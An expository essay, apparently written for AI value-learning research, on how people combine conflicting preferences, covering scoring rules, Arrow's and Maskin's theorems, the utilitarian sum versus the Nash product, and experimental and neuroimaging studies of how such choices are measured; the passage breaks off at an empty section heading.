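# How People Combine Conflicting Preferences: Building a Descriptive Model

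## What it means to describe how people combine preferences

Preference aggregation means combining several conflicting preferences into one choice. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied how an electorate or a committee should turn many rankings into a single decision. People also combine preferences informally, many times a day. A descriptive model of preference aggregation describes how they do this. Researchers judge it by how well it predicts people's choices, including those that look unwise or unfair.

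Choices that involve conflicting preferences differ in whose preferences they are and who decides. A dieter choosing one dessert is drawn to the cake for its taste and to the fruit for its healthiness, so the competing motives belong to the person who decides. A host who has to cook one dish for guests who disagree about what is good decides about other people's preferences. When a few friends have to settle on a restaurant, each has both a preference and a say.

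Experimenters usually replace the host, who also eats the meal, with a planner, someone who chooses for others and has no stake in the outcome. The distinction between one person and several is also not always sharp. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky's *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988) described even an individual's decision as "an act of compromise among the different selves".

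A 2018 post from AI Safety Camp, a program where small teams try out AI safety research, listed this kind of descriptive model as future work for value learning. Value learning is the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human ones. Older research on the question is spread across psychology, economics, neuroscience, political science and computer science.

### Profiles, rules and two kinds of information

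Suppose the host can cook curry, pasta or stew for three guests. Guests 1 and 2 rank curry first, pasta second and stew last. Guest 3 ranks them in the reverse order. These three rankings form a preference profile, a list with one ranking for each person. The dieter's profile has one ranking for each motive or criterion, with the desserts ranked once by taste and once by health. An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes a preference profile and returns a choice. If $R_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ rankings and $F$ is the rule, the choice is $F(R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n)$.

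The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry defines an aggregation rule as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which need not be a set of instructions. Two hosts who reason differently still follow the same rule if they would serve the same dish for every possible profile of their guests' rankings. Three guests can rank three dishes, without ties, in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and a rule assigns one of the three dishes to each of those profiles, so there are 3²¹⁶ possible rules, a number with more than a hundred digits. No experiment could search through them all, so researchers have to start from a shortlist.

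The host's profile so far contains only ordinal information, which is the order in which each guest ranks the options. Cardinal information also includes how much a guest prefers one dish to another, and this can determine which meal the host chooses. The two sets of invented enjoyment scores below are consistent with the same three rankings.

| | Curry | Pasta | Stew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: guests 1 and 2, each | 8 | 7 | 2 |
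| Case A: guest 3 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Case A: total | 16 | 22 | 13 |
| Case B: guests 1 and 2, each | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Case B: guest 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Case B: total | 23 | 10 | 7 |

A host who wants the largest total serves pasta in case A and curry in case B, but a host who knows only the rankings cannot tell the two cases apart.

Adding the scores also assumes that a point for guest 1 is worth the same as a point for guest 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people. Unit comparisons measure one person's gain against another's, and adding scores requires them. Level comparisons establish whether one person is better off than another, and a host needs them to look after whoever would enjoy the meal least. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. Amartya Sen replied that someone who ranks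 outcomes by social welfare may be justified in making such comparisons.

A descriptive model can leave that dispute open, since it only has to capture whether people act as if they make such comparisons, and apparently they do. In *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (2024), Ambuehl and Bernheim studied people who chose on behalf of others. These people knew how the others ranked the options but might have no cardinal information. They cared about the ranks themselves and also used them to infer how strongly the others felt. Experimenters who provide only rankings therefore cannot assume that participants ignore strength of preference.

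### What people choose, what they call fair, and what they ought to choose

The dish a host serves, the dish the host would call fair, and the dish the host ought to serve may all be different, so evidence about one is not enough to determine the others.

Bell and colleagues use different standards to judge descriptive models, normative rules and prescriptive advice. A descriptive model should match the choices people are observed to make. A normative rule, which people recommend because it satisfies principles they think are right, should give an acceptable ideal of rational choice. Prescriptive advice should help real people decide better. An objection to a normative rule therefore need not be an objection to a descriptive model, or the other way round.

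Take a diner who picks cake over fruit, fruit over yogurt, and yogurt over cake. Most normative theories treat this circle as a fault. A descriptive model has to predict it, and Bell and colleagues list several ways it could arise. The diner may have changed their mind between choices, or chosen partly at random, or noticed different qualities in each pair. Or the diner may contain three "selves", each perfectly orderly, who decide by majority:

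- the first ranks cake, then fruit, then yogurt;
- the second ranks fruit, then yogurt, then cake;
- the third ranks yogurt, then cake, then fruit.

Two of the three prefer cake to fruit, two prefer fruit to yogurt, and two prefer yogurt to cake. We can't tell from this circle alone which explanation is true. This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether we could, even in principle, use the data to tell one model from another.

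The two kinds of theory borrow from each other. Economists often use a model of ideally rational agents as a first approximation to real ones, and researchers can test a voting rule as a description of behavior even if its inventor meant it as a recommendation. Impossibility theorems carry over less directly. Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can satisfy five modest-looking conditions at once. This matters a great deal to someone designing a constitution, but it leaves open which condition ordinary people give up and how often the problematic combinations of rankings occur. Regenwetter's review *Perspectives on Preference Aggregation* (2009) notes that the classical results concern what can go wrong across all conceivable electorates, and that whether it goes wrong with people's real preferences is an empirical matter.

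People's statements about what is fair are another kind of data. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021) reports an experiment on schemes in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Participants chose bundles of projects and ranked verbal descriptions of the principles behind such choices. One measure of a voter's benefit, based on the number of projects, did well in both tasks. Another was supported mainly by the rankings and by the half of the study in which the aim was to maximize the sum of benefits. When the aim was to maximize the product of benefits, participants chose bundles inconsistently, which the researchers attributed partly to the harder arithmetic. People may endorse a principle but fail to apply it reliably, and a survey of opinions about fairness would not show this.

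### What a complete model has to specify

A testable model needs six parts: the inputs, the rule, the weights, the errors, the differences between people, and the range of situations it covers. For example, March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, built a model of the dieter's problem with nearly all of these parts. They had 70 people choose between tastier and healthier foods, once hungry and once after a protein shake.

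The inputs are the preferences in the profile, and researchers have to measure them separately from the choice under study. March and Gluth had six measures for each food, including ratings of taste and health, calorie content and an official nutrition grade. Two underlying dimensions, roughly health and taste, accounted for 81% of the variation, so the researchers had reason to describe the conflict with two entries instead of six. Inputs can also shift with the wording of a question. Bell and colleagues recount a study in which patients, students and physicians chose between two treatments for lung cancer. When the figures showed how many people die, 61% preferred the treatment with no immediate deaths but worse five-year survival, compared with 37% when the same figures showed how many people live.

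The rule and its weights come next. At its core the March and Gluth model is a weighted sum. Leaving out the part that tracks where people look, the appeal of cake over fruit is

$$\omega \times (\text{taste advantage of cake}) + (1-\omega) \times (\text{health advantage of cake})$$

where $\omega$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on taste. Say cake is 4 points ahead on taste and 5 points behind on health. At $\omega = 0.5$ the result is −0.5 and the model favors fruit; at $\omega = 0.6$ it is +0.4 and the model favors cake. Nothing about the desserts or the rule has changed. In the fitted model the weight on taste was above one half in both sessions, and higher when people were hungry.

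People also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so a model has to account for error. March and Gluth treat a decision as evidence that builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. Their model predicts how probable each choice is and how long it takes, so a single surprising choice doesn't refute it.

Errors become harder to handle once the data come from many people. If 60% of hosts serve pasta, perhaps 60% of them always would and the rest never would, or perhaps every host leans slightly towards pasta and serves it six times out of ten. Repeated choices from each host can distinguish these possibilities, but a single choice cannot. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) allows for both. Each person's preference is a population average plus a personal deviation, $y_i^* = \mu + \eta_i$, and their decisions also contain noise, possibly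 more for some people than for others. The paper also examines experiments on preference reversals, in which people seem to prefer one option when they choose and another when they put a value on each. Nearly all the published results are compatible with stable preferences, assuming only that everyone's noise is symmetric, so a modeler who leaves out noise may try to explain a change of preference that never happened.

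People can also differ in the inputs to a choice, such as how good a food tastes to them, and not only in the weights they give those inputs. *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices* (2023) reports a difference in weights: people with high self-control take both taste and health into account, while people with less give more weight to taste. But *The dynamics of self-control* (2019) found that people who habitually restrain their eating chose healthier food without any sign of inner conflict, and that their taste ratings followed a food's healthiness more closely than other people's did. Perhaps these dieters have little to resist because the healthy food tastes better to them. Both explanations can predict that a dieter will order fruit instead of cake, but they predict different ratings of the cake's taste, which is one reason to measure inputs directly.

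The last part, the range of situations, is the easiest to leave unstated. In the formal theory, a rule applies to a fixed set of people and options, so majority rule for two people is strictly a different rule from majority rule for three. A model fitted to hosts with three guests cannot predict what hosts will do with four unless the modeler assumes how the rule extends to the larger group.

### Why a model of one task may fail on another

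Mathematical results carry over between the three tasks more easily than empirical findings do. Arrow's theorem applies to one person's several criteria just as it does to several voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that how much the theorem matters in a given case depends on whether its assumptions are plausible there. Similarly, a finding about how people behave in one task may not hold in another.

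Hosts seem to care about sparing each guest a bad outcome, which a weighted sum leaves out. In *Group modeling* (2004), Masthoff gave people the ratings of a group of viewers and had them choose what the group should watch. Some of their choices followed the average rating, while others avoided anything that would make one viewer miserable. Ambuehl and Bernheim likewise found that most people put more weight on sparing others their least-preferred outcome than on getting them their favorite. In the dieter's weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough gain in taste makes up for any loss in health. A host who refuses to serve a dish that one guest hates, however much the others love it, is using a different kind of rule, not the same formula with different weights.

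The friends' preferences may change as they talk, whereas a planner works from a fixed list of other people's rankings. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups* (2015), put people into groups of five to decide how generously to repay a gift, or how much risk to take in a lottery. Each member first stated in private what they would choose for the whole group, knowing that this choice might be carried out. Then the five talked freely and agreed on an answer. The results ruled out both the simple account that every member counts equally and the one that only the middle member counts. Members' later private choices also moved towards what their previous group had decided, so the discussion had persuaded some of them as well as producing a compromise.

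Friends can also bluff. Someone who would happily eat Thai food may claim to hate it to get pizza. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three outcomes are possible and the rule always picks a single winner, under every rule except dictatorship someone can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by giving a false ranking. What people say in a group is therefore weaker evidence of what they prefer than a private rating is.

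Findings about one conflict may not apply to another, even within the same person. The 70 people who chose between foods also chose between a smaller book voucher soon and a larger one later, and between money for themselves and money for a charity. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) had expected hunger to make people more impatient, more selfish and more drawn to tasty food. Only the effect on food was statistically significant, but that alone is weak evidence of a real difference, because the estimated effect on impatience was almost as large (0.188 against 0.198) and only less certain. The fitted model gives better evidence, because hunger changed the weights in food choices but not in the other two kinds of choice. A modeler who wants to use one set of weights for the dieter, the host and the friends would have to check that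 it fits the same people in all three tasks.

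## The rules people might be following

*Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) takes its shortlist of possible rules from the theory of voting and welfare. Theorists recommended many of these rules as ways preferences should be combined, but each rule also predicts what a person who follows it will choose, so it can serve as a hypothesis about behavior.

### Rules that use rankings

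Four rules for rankings matter most here:

- Plurality picks the option that the largest number of people rank first.
- Antiplurality picks the option that the fewest people rank last.
- The Borda rule gives equally spaced points for the ranks, such as 2, 1 and 0, and picks the option with the most points.
- The Condorcet rule picks the Condorcet winner, which is the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

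Plurality, antiplurality and Borda are all scoring rules: they give points for each rank and pick the option with the most points. With three options, we can always set the score for first place to 1 and the score for last place to 0. The rule then depends on a single number, $s$, the score of a middle rank:

$$\text{score} = (\text{number who rank it first}) + s \times (\text{number who rank it second})$$

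Plurality has $s = 0$, Borda has $s = 1/2$ and antiplurality has $s = 1$. Moving a guest from their last choice to their middle one adds $s$ points, and moving them from their middle choice to their first adds $1 - s$. A host with $s$ above one half therefore cares more about sparing guests their least favorite dish than about serving them their favorite.

Suppose the host has five guests. Four rank curry first, pasta second and stew last, and the fifth ranks them in reverse order. Curry beats each other dish by four votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. Curry scores 4 whatever the value of $s$, pasta scores $5s$ and stew scores 1.

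| Scoring rule | Curry | Pasta | Stew | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality ($s = 0$) | 4 | 0 | 1 | Curry |
| Borda ($s = 0.5$) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | Curry |
| $s = 0.8$ | 4 | 4 | 1 | Curry or pasta |
| Antiplurality ($s = 1$) | 4 | 5 | 1 | Pasta |

Pasta wins only if $s$ is above 0.8, so a host who uses a scoring rule and serves pasta must put a very high value on compromise. We learn much less if the host serves curry, because plurality, Borda and Condorcet all lead to it. If one of the four changed sides, curry's score would fall to 3 and pasta would win whenever $s$ was above 0.6. A host who uses a scoring rule and serves curry in the first case and pasta in the second therefore has an $s$ between 0.6 and 0.8.

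Some profiles, such as the three selves who disagree about cake, fruit and yogurt, have no Condorcet winner. Anyone who follows the Condorcet rule needs a fallback for such cases, and Black's method uses the Borda rule. Ambuehl and Bernheim's shortlist also included runoff rules and supermajority rules. Runoff rules drop the lowest-scoring option and then compare the rest. Supermajority rules count one option as better than another only if a large enough share of people prefer it.

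### Rules that use amounts

When the host knows how much each person gains, more rules become possible. Let $u_i$ be the benefit to person $i$. The utilitarian sum picks the option with the largest $\sum_i u_i$, the Nash product picks the one with the largest $\prod_i u_i$, and maximin picks the one with the largest $\min_i u_i$, the benefit to whoever gains least.

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise among proposals from a local health department. In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size. One proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saves each group $51.

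| | 1, 101, 101 | 51, 51, 51 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 203 | 153 | Unequal |
| Nash product | 10,201 | 132,651 | Equal |
| Maximin | 1 | 51 | Equal |

The Nash product depends on the starting point from which we measure benefits. Suppose each group already had $1,000, and the planner multiplied the groups' totals instead of their gains. The unequal proposal would then win, with a product of about 1.21 billion against 1.16 billion. Adding $1,000 for every group doesn't change which proposal has the larger sum or the larger minimum. A modeler who tests the Nash product therefore has to specify the starting point.

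The sum, the product and maximin belong to one family, with a parameter $\alpha$ for inequality aversion:

$$W_\alpha = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \log u_i$$

All benefits have to be positive. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the utilitarian sum. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the sum of logarithms, which gives the same choices as the Nash product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the choices approach those of maximin. When $\alpha$ is above 1, $u^{1-\alpha}$ shrinks as $u$ grows, but dividing by the negative number $1-\alpha$ reverses this, so a larger benefit still counts as better.

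An extra dollar for someone who gains $u$ has a weight of $u^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an extra dollar for the group that gains $1 counts about ten times as much as one for the group that gains $101, and with $\alpha = 1$ it counts 101 times as much. In the medical example, the equal proposal wins when $\alpha$ is above about 0.47. A person who chooses it has rejected the plain sum, but could be using the Nash product, maximin or a rule less averse to inequality than either.

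Another way to include fairness is to subtract a penalty for inequality from the sum. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt introduced a well-known model of this type, and Moore and colleagues extended it to someone who chooses for several groups. With $\lambda$ as the weight on inequality and groups of equal size, their version amounts to

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_i u_i \;-\; \lambda \times (\text{average gap between two groups})$$

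The gaps in the unequal proposal are 100, 100 and 0, an average of 66.7. The equal proposal has no gaps, and it wins if $\lambda$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. This looks much like the result for $\alpha$, but the two models can differ on improvements that benefit everyone. Every member of the $\alpha$ family ranks gains of (11, 11, 40) above gains of (10, 10, 10). The inequality penalty reverses that ranking if $\lambda$ is above about 0.62, because the third group gains so much more than the others.

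### Arrow's theorem

None of the rules for rankings has every property that theorists would like, and Arrow proved that no such rule could. His theorem is about methods that turn a profile into a complete collective ranking, from which a host can then take the best available dish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions, which in the host's case are:

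- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works for every possible combination of guests' rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every guest prefers curry to pasta, the collective ranking puts curry above pasta.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no guest whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
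- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Whether curry ranks above pasta depends only on how each guest compares those two dishes. Where the guests put stew makes no difference.

With more than two options, no method meets all five. The general proof is longer, but a short argument covers three guests and three dishes if the method treats all guests alike and all dishes alike. By independence, a vote of two to one between any two dishes must then always have the same effect. If the dish with two votes always wins, the profile of the three selves gives a circle, and if it always loses, the circle runs the other way. The only other possibility is that two to one always counts as a tie. Now let the guests have these rankings:

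1. curry, stew, pasta
2. pasta, curry, stew
3. curry, pasta, stew

Curry and pasta tie, and so do pasta and stew, so curry and stew must tie as well. But all three guests prefer curry to stew, so this last tie breaks the Pareto condition.

The same argument applies if the three rankings are one dieter's rankings of desserts by taste, health and price, rather than those of three guests. The dieter's method would have to work for any such rankings, produce no circles, choose a dessert that is better on every criterion, never let one criterion always decide, and compare cake with fruit without regard to yogurt. These are the same five conditions, so the same theorem applies. Kenneth May used this parallel in 1954 to suggest that people's choices between pairs of options sometimes go round in a circle because they prefer whichever option is better on more criteria.

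The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, whereas a person can change their mind, so it makes no sense to require a method that works for every possible ranking. Her objection is weaker for a criterion like taste, since a dieter may rank the same desserts differently when hungry. Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use cardinal information, meaning the size of each difference, which Arrow's framework excludes. A weighted sum of taste and health uses this information. Sen showed that cardinal information is not enough by itself, because the amounts must also be comparable. The dieter's weights on taste and health provide the comparison.

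People can still have a stable rule, because a stable rule only has to give the same answer whenever the same set of rankings comes up. For example, a host could always serve the Borda winner, which violates independence, or always serve what Grandmother likes, which violates non-dictatorship. Ambuehl and Bernheim found that people's principles for combining rankings were stable across different kinds of decisions.

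Some hosts may never meet a profile that forces them to break one of the conditions. Suppose a host is only choosing between a mild, medium or hot curry, and each guest likes a version less the further it is from their favorite strength. Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of guests, majority votes then always produce a ranking, with the middle guest's favorite at the top.

### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

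The Borda rule breaks the independence condition, and Condorcet attacked it for this long before Arrow. He wrote in 1788 that the rule "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments" (quoted in Ambuehl and Bernheim). For example, to decide between Peter and Paul, the rule uses votes that compare one of them with Jack.

Condorcet also gave a numerical example with 81 voters and three candidates, which Barnett recounts in *The French Connection*. A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But 39 voters rank B first and 31 rank B second, while 31 rank A first and 39 rank A second. B scores $39 + 31s$ and A scores $31 + 39s$, so B is ahead by $8(1-s)$. Every scoring rule with $s$ below 1 picks B, and under antiplurality, where $s = 1$, A and B tie. Unlike the profile with five guests, a profile like this can distinguish someone who follows Condorcet from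 someone who follows Borda.

Borda defended his rule by arguing that ranks carry information about strength of preference. If a voter ranks three candidates, we have no reason to think the middle one is closer to the top than to the bottom, so Borda spaced the points equally.

Maskin (2024) turned this defense into a theorem in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. In a version of one of his examples, a canteen serves 100 people, of whom 45 rank curry first, stew second and pasta last, and the other 55 rank pasta first, curry second and stew last. With $s = 1/2$, curry wins with 72.5 points to pasta's 55. Then the 45 move stew to last place. Curry still has 72.5 points, but pasta now has 77.5 and wins. The Borda rule therefore violates independence, because the winner changed from curry to pasta although nobody changed how they rank those two against each other.

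Maskin argued that this switch is reasonable. Suppose a diner's enjoyment of the three dishes is 10, 6 and 1, but we know only how the diner ranks them. If stew is in the middle, curry and pasta score 10 and 1, a gap of 9. If stew is at the bottom, they score 10 and 6, a gap of 4. For any three numbers, the gap is larger on average when stew is in the middle, provided we have no prior reason to treat the dishes differently. Where the 45 rank stew is therefore evidence of how much they care about having curry instead of pasta.

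He replaced Arrow's condition with a weaker one. The collective ranking of two options has to stay the same only if everyone still ranks the two in the same order and still has the same number of other options between them. Under this condition, moving stew may change the result.

The weaker condition still rules out plurality. In Maskin's example from the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 35% rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump. Trump wins under plurality, though 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% move Rubio to the bottom, Kasich wins. No voter ranked Rubio between Trump and Kasich, so Maskin's condition does not allow the result to change.

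Maskin proved that only the Borda rule meets this condition along with several others that nearly all familiar methods satisfy, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. The reason is easy to see if we consider only scoring rules. Someone who ranks curry first and pasta second gives curry a lead of $1 - s$. Someone who ranks stew first, curry second and pasta last gives it a lead of $s$. Nothing comes between curry and pasta in either ranking, so the condition requires the leads to be equal, which makes $s$ one half. A planner who puts extra weight on avoiding last places therefore violates even Maskin's weaker condition.

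The Borda rule gives stranger results when there are many options. In an example from Nehring's *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023), 99% of people rank *a* first and *b* second, while the other 1% rank *b* first and *a* last. If there are also 100 other options that everyone ranks below *b*, the Borda rule picks *b*. The few people who prefer *b* put all the extra options between it and *a*, which the rule counts as an enormously strong preference. This is a serious objection to Borda as a normative rule for long lists, but a weaker one to Borda as a description of how people choose among three dishes.

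### Arguments for the sum and for the product

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the utilitarian sum in 1955. He assumed that each person and the planner obey the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, so they rank gambles by expected utility. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the planner is too. It follows that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

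For example, with two guests, curry might give them utilities of 10 and 0, stew 0 and 10, and pasta 5 each. Tossing a coin between curry and stew gives each guest an expected utility of 5, the same as pasta, so both are indifferent between the toss and pasta. The host must then be indifferent too. A host who ranks gambles by expected utility values the toss at the average of the values of curry and stew. Pasta must therefore have that same value, so the host cannot rank it above both of the other dishes.

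Many hosts might well think pasta is better than both, because everyone gets a meal they like. The Nash product also ranks pasta first, with 25 for pasta and 0 for each of the others. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, used a similar example to show that the Nash product conflicts with the axioms of rational choice under risk. Applied to expected utilities, it ranks the coin toss above either of the dishes the toss could lead to. Someone who finds the toss fairer than serving curry may see this conflict as a reason to reject the axioms.

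Harsanyi's result also doesn't determine the weights. A host who counts one guest's preferences twice still satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, so equal weights need a separate argument for impartiality. Maskin mentions another common criticism. The theorem's utilities describe how people choose among gambles, which may not reflect how strongly they feel, and it is doubtful that attitudes to risk should matter when the choice involves no risk.

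Nash derived the product in 1950 from four conditions on the outcome of bargaining between two people, each of whom has a fallback if they fail to agree:

- No other possible outcome is better for both.
- If the two are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero point or the unit of either person's utility makes no difference to the outcome.
- Removing outcomes that the two would not have chosen makes no difference either.

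The derivation also assumes that any two possible outcomes can be mixed, for instance by lottery. We can choose units so that each person gains 1 from the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallback. Every possible outcome then has gains that add up to 2 or less. If every outcome with gains adding up to 2 or less were possible, the two people would be in identical positions, and the first two conditions would give each of them 1. Removing the outcomes that are not possible leaves this choice unchanged.

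The product does not require us to compare one person's gain with another's, because changing the units of anyone's gains does not affect which option has the largest product. Doubling all of guest 3's numbers doubles the product for every dish, so the same dish still has the largest product, but it could change which dish has the largest sum. However, Nash derived the product for bargaining with lotteries allowed. A planner who picks one of three fixed proposals is in a different situation, so we cannot conclude from Nash's proof that the product describes the planner's choice.

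### Turning an axiom into a prediction

An axiom such as independence usually concerns how choices in two cases relate, so testing it takes at least two cases. We can test independence by showing the same planner both canteen profiles, some time apart. If the planner strictly prefers curry to pasta in the first case, independence implies that they will not serve pasta in the second. A planner who follows Borda will switch to pasta.

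A single switch is weak evidence because choices are noisy. A better measure is how much more often planners switch when stew moves than when nothing changes. A planner who makes the same choice both times may still be using a rule that breaks independence in other cases. For example, plurality picks pasta both times, with 55 first places against 45, but it breaks independence in the Republican primary example.

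Ambuehl and Bernheim tested the related axiom that removing an option a person did not choose should leave their choice unchanged. Planners' choices conformed to the axiom when they could no longer choose the option but still saw where everyone ranked it, but violated it severely when the researchers also deleted the option from the rankings. The planners had apparently used the unchosen option to judge how strongly people felt about the others, much as Maskin argued one should.

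### One rule or several

The planners' reactions bear on whether we should expect a single rule at all. Peitler and Schlag looked for a universal rule and concluded that there is "no single unifying rule". They pointed out that Arrow's framework implicitly assumes that how two options compare does not depend on what other options are available. In Sen's earlier counterexample, a polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take that same apple if there is another one.

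Peitler and Schlag strengthened some of Arrow's other conditions and then relaxed either the hidden assumption or independence. Each change led to a different rule, but both rules rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then add the utilities across people. One rule uses the worst and best options on the current menu, and the other uses the worst and best of all the options that could have been on it.

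This difference can change which dish the host serves. In case A of the host's table of enjoyment scores, guests 1 and 2 each gave curry 8, pasta 7 and stew 2, and guest 3 gave them 0, 8 and 9. After rescaling, pasta has the largest total, 2.56 against 2 for curry and 1 for stew. Suppose the host then runs out of stew. If the host rescales using only the current menu, each guest's scores become 1 for the dish they prefer and 0 for the other, and curry wins by 2 to 1. If the host still counts stew as a dish that could have been served, the totals do not change and pasta wins. Ambuehl and Bernheim's planners behaved more like a host who still counts stew, since removing an option changed their choices only when it also disappeared from the rankings.

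Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining, where people should ignore outcomes that nobody would agree to. For public policy, they recommend the rule based on all possible options, so that a series of decisions stays consistent. These recommendations are normative, but they give a modeler reason to test whether the same person uses different rules in different settings. Peitler and Schlag also warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each application could justify almost any choice. Similarly, a modeler has to decide which options count as context before looking at the choices, or the model could fit any of them.

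## Measuring preferences and choosing cases that tell the rules apart

Before collecting choices to find out which rule people follow, a researcher has to measure the preferences that people will combine and find cases in which the rules disagree. If every rule on the shortlist predicts that a host will serve pasta, seeing the host serve pasta doesn't show which rule they followed.

### Rankings, ratings, prices and choices

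Rankings are easy to collect, but they don't show how much people care. Ratings do, provided that people use the scale in the same way. Suppose a host asks two guests, Ana and Ben, to rate curry and pasta from 0 to 10, and Ana never rates anything above 5.

| | Curry | Pasta |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 4 | 2 |
| Ben's ratings | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |
| Total after doubling Ana's ratings | 13 | 12 |

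Pasta has the larger total if we take the ratings at face value, but curry wins if we double Ana's ratings to make up for her caution. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive number does not change how that agent ranks the options. It can change which option wins when we add that agent's numbers to someone else's.

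We could instead rescale everyone's ratings so that their worst dish scores 0 and their best scores 1, as Peitler and Schlag's rules do. With only two dishes, Ana's and Ben's favorites each get one point and tie. Rescaling also assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, which is wrong if Ben loves pasta and Ana would happily eat either dish.

Willingness to pay has a common unit, since we can ask both guests how many dollars they would give to have their favorite. But Ben may offer more than Ana because he is richer, even if he doesn't care more. Choices between gambles can also yield numbers, but those numbers reflect both how much people want something and how they feel about risk.

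Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, proposed comparing the strength of people's preferences by asking questions such as "Do you prefer cake to fruit more than you prefer fruit to yogurt?", without using money or gambles. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank cake first, fruit second and yogurt last, but Ana answers yes and Ben answers no. Ana's preference for cake over fruit then ranks higher among her preferences than Ben's does among his, and Gerasimou takes this to mean that she prefers cake to fruit more than he does. This inference could be wrong if Ana hardly cares about dessert.

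Choices show what people actually do, but a single choice between two dishes shows only which one the person ranked higher, and it may be a mistake. Varying the amounts also shows how much people value each option relative to the other. For example, if someone is indifferent between one slice of cake and three apples, a slice is worth three apples to them. Researchers still need to measure the preferences being combined separately from the choice they are trying to explain. If they infer that guests like pasta because the host served it, almost any rule will fit.

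### Comparing one person's preference with another's

Gerasimou quotes an example from John Harsanyi in which someone with a spare concert ticket wonders which friend would enjoy the concert most. In *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization*, Soutschek, Burke and colleagues (2024) used food and a brain scanner to study how people make such comparisons.

William Haseltine's *How Your Brain Makes Utilitarian Decisions* describes the design. The 46 participants rated foods, and the researchers picked two for each person, a preferred food A and a less preferred food B. Participants then chose between different quantities of A and B for themselves. Next, over 312 trials, they predicted the choices of two other people with opposite tastes and learned each time whether they were right. Finally, they chose how to distribute A and B between those two people. For this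 last task, the researchers did not tell them how to decide and offered no reward.

One of the choices was between these distributions:

- one A for person 1 and five B for person 2;
- five A for person 1 and one B for person 2.

Let $a$ be the value of a unit of A to person 1, and $b$ the value of a unit of B to person 2. If value grows in proportion to quantity, the totals are $a + 5b$ and $5a + b$, so the second distribution has the larger total exactly when $a$ is greater than $b$. The choices each person makes for themselves can't show whether it is. If person 1 would swap one A for three B, then A is worth three times as much as B to person 1, but it may still be worth less than B is to person 2. Participants who tried to maximize the total must therefore have assumed something about how value to one person compares with value to the other.

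Soutschek and colleagues looked for such a common scale in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that earlier studies had linked to reward. They used a statistical method to match patterns of activity to values. The patterns in this region tracked both how strongly the other people preferred an option and the total welfare of the two, in the same neural code. According to Haseltine, the code was the same for both people despite their opposite tastes, but it differed from the code for the participants' own preferences.

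This is good evidence that people can represent other people's preferences on one scale and choose as if they were maximizing a sum. It doesn't show that the scale is accurate, because a person could apply a consistent exchange rate between two people even if the rate had little to do with how much each of them enjoys the food.

Brain activity that tracks the sum also doesn't rule out the Nash product or maximin, because an option with a large sum often has a large product too. Scanner studies, like questionnaire studies, need cases in which the rules disagree. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people divide harm between one person and a group of three, to contrast utilitarian preferences with two kinds of preferences that follow other moral rules.

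Imaging also finds only correlations. To test whether people need a brain region for a task, researchers can study patients with damage to it. Such studies have had mixed results. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* reports the impairment named in its title. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, however, people with medial prefrontal damage still learned how patient or impulsive someone else was, with about 80% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). Healthy participants scored 81% to 85%, and people with damage elsewhere in the brain did about as well as those with medial prefrontal damage. Even if patients can learn what each person wants, they may have trouble comparing one person's wants with another's.

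### Testing what aggregation methods assume

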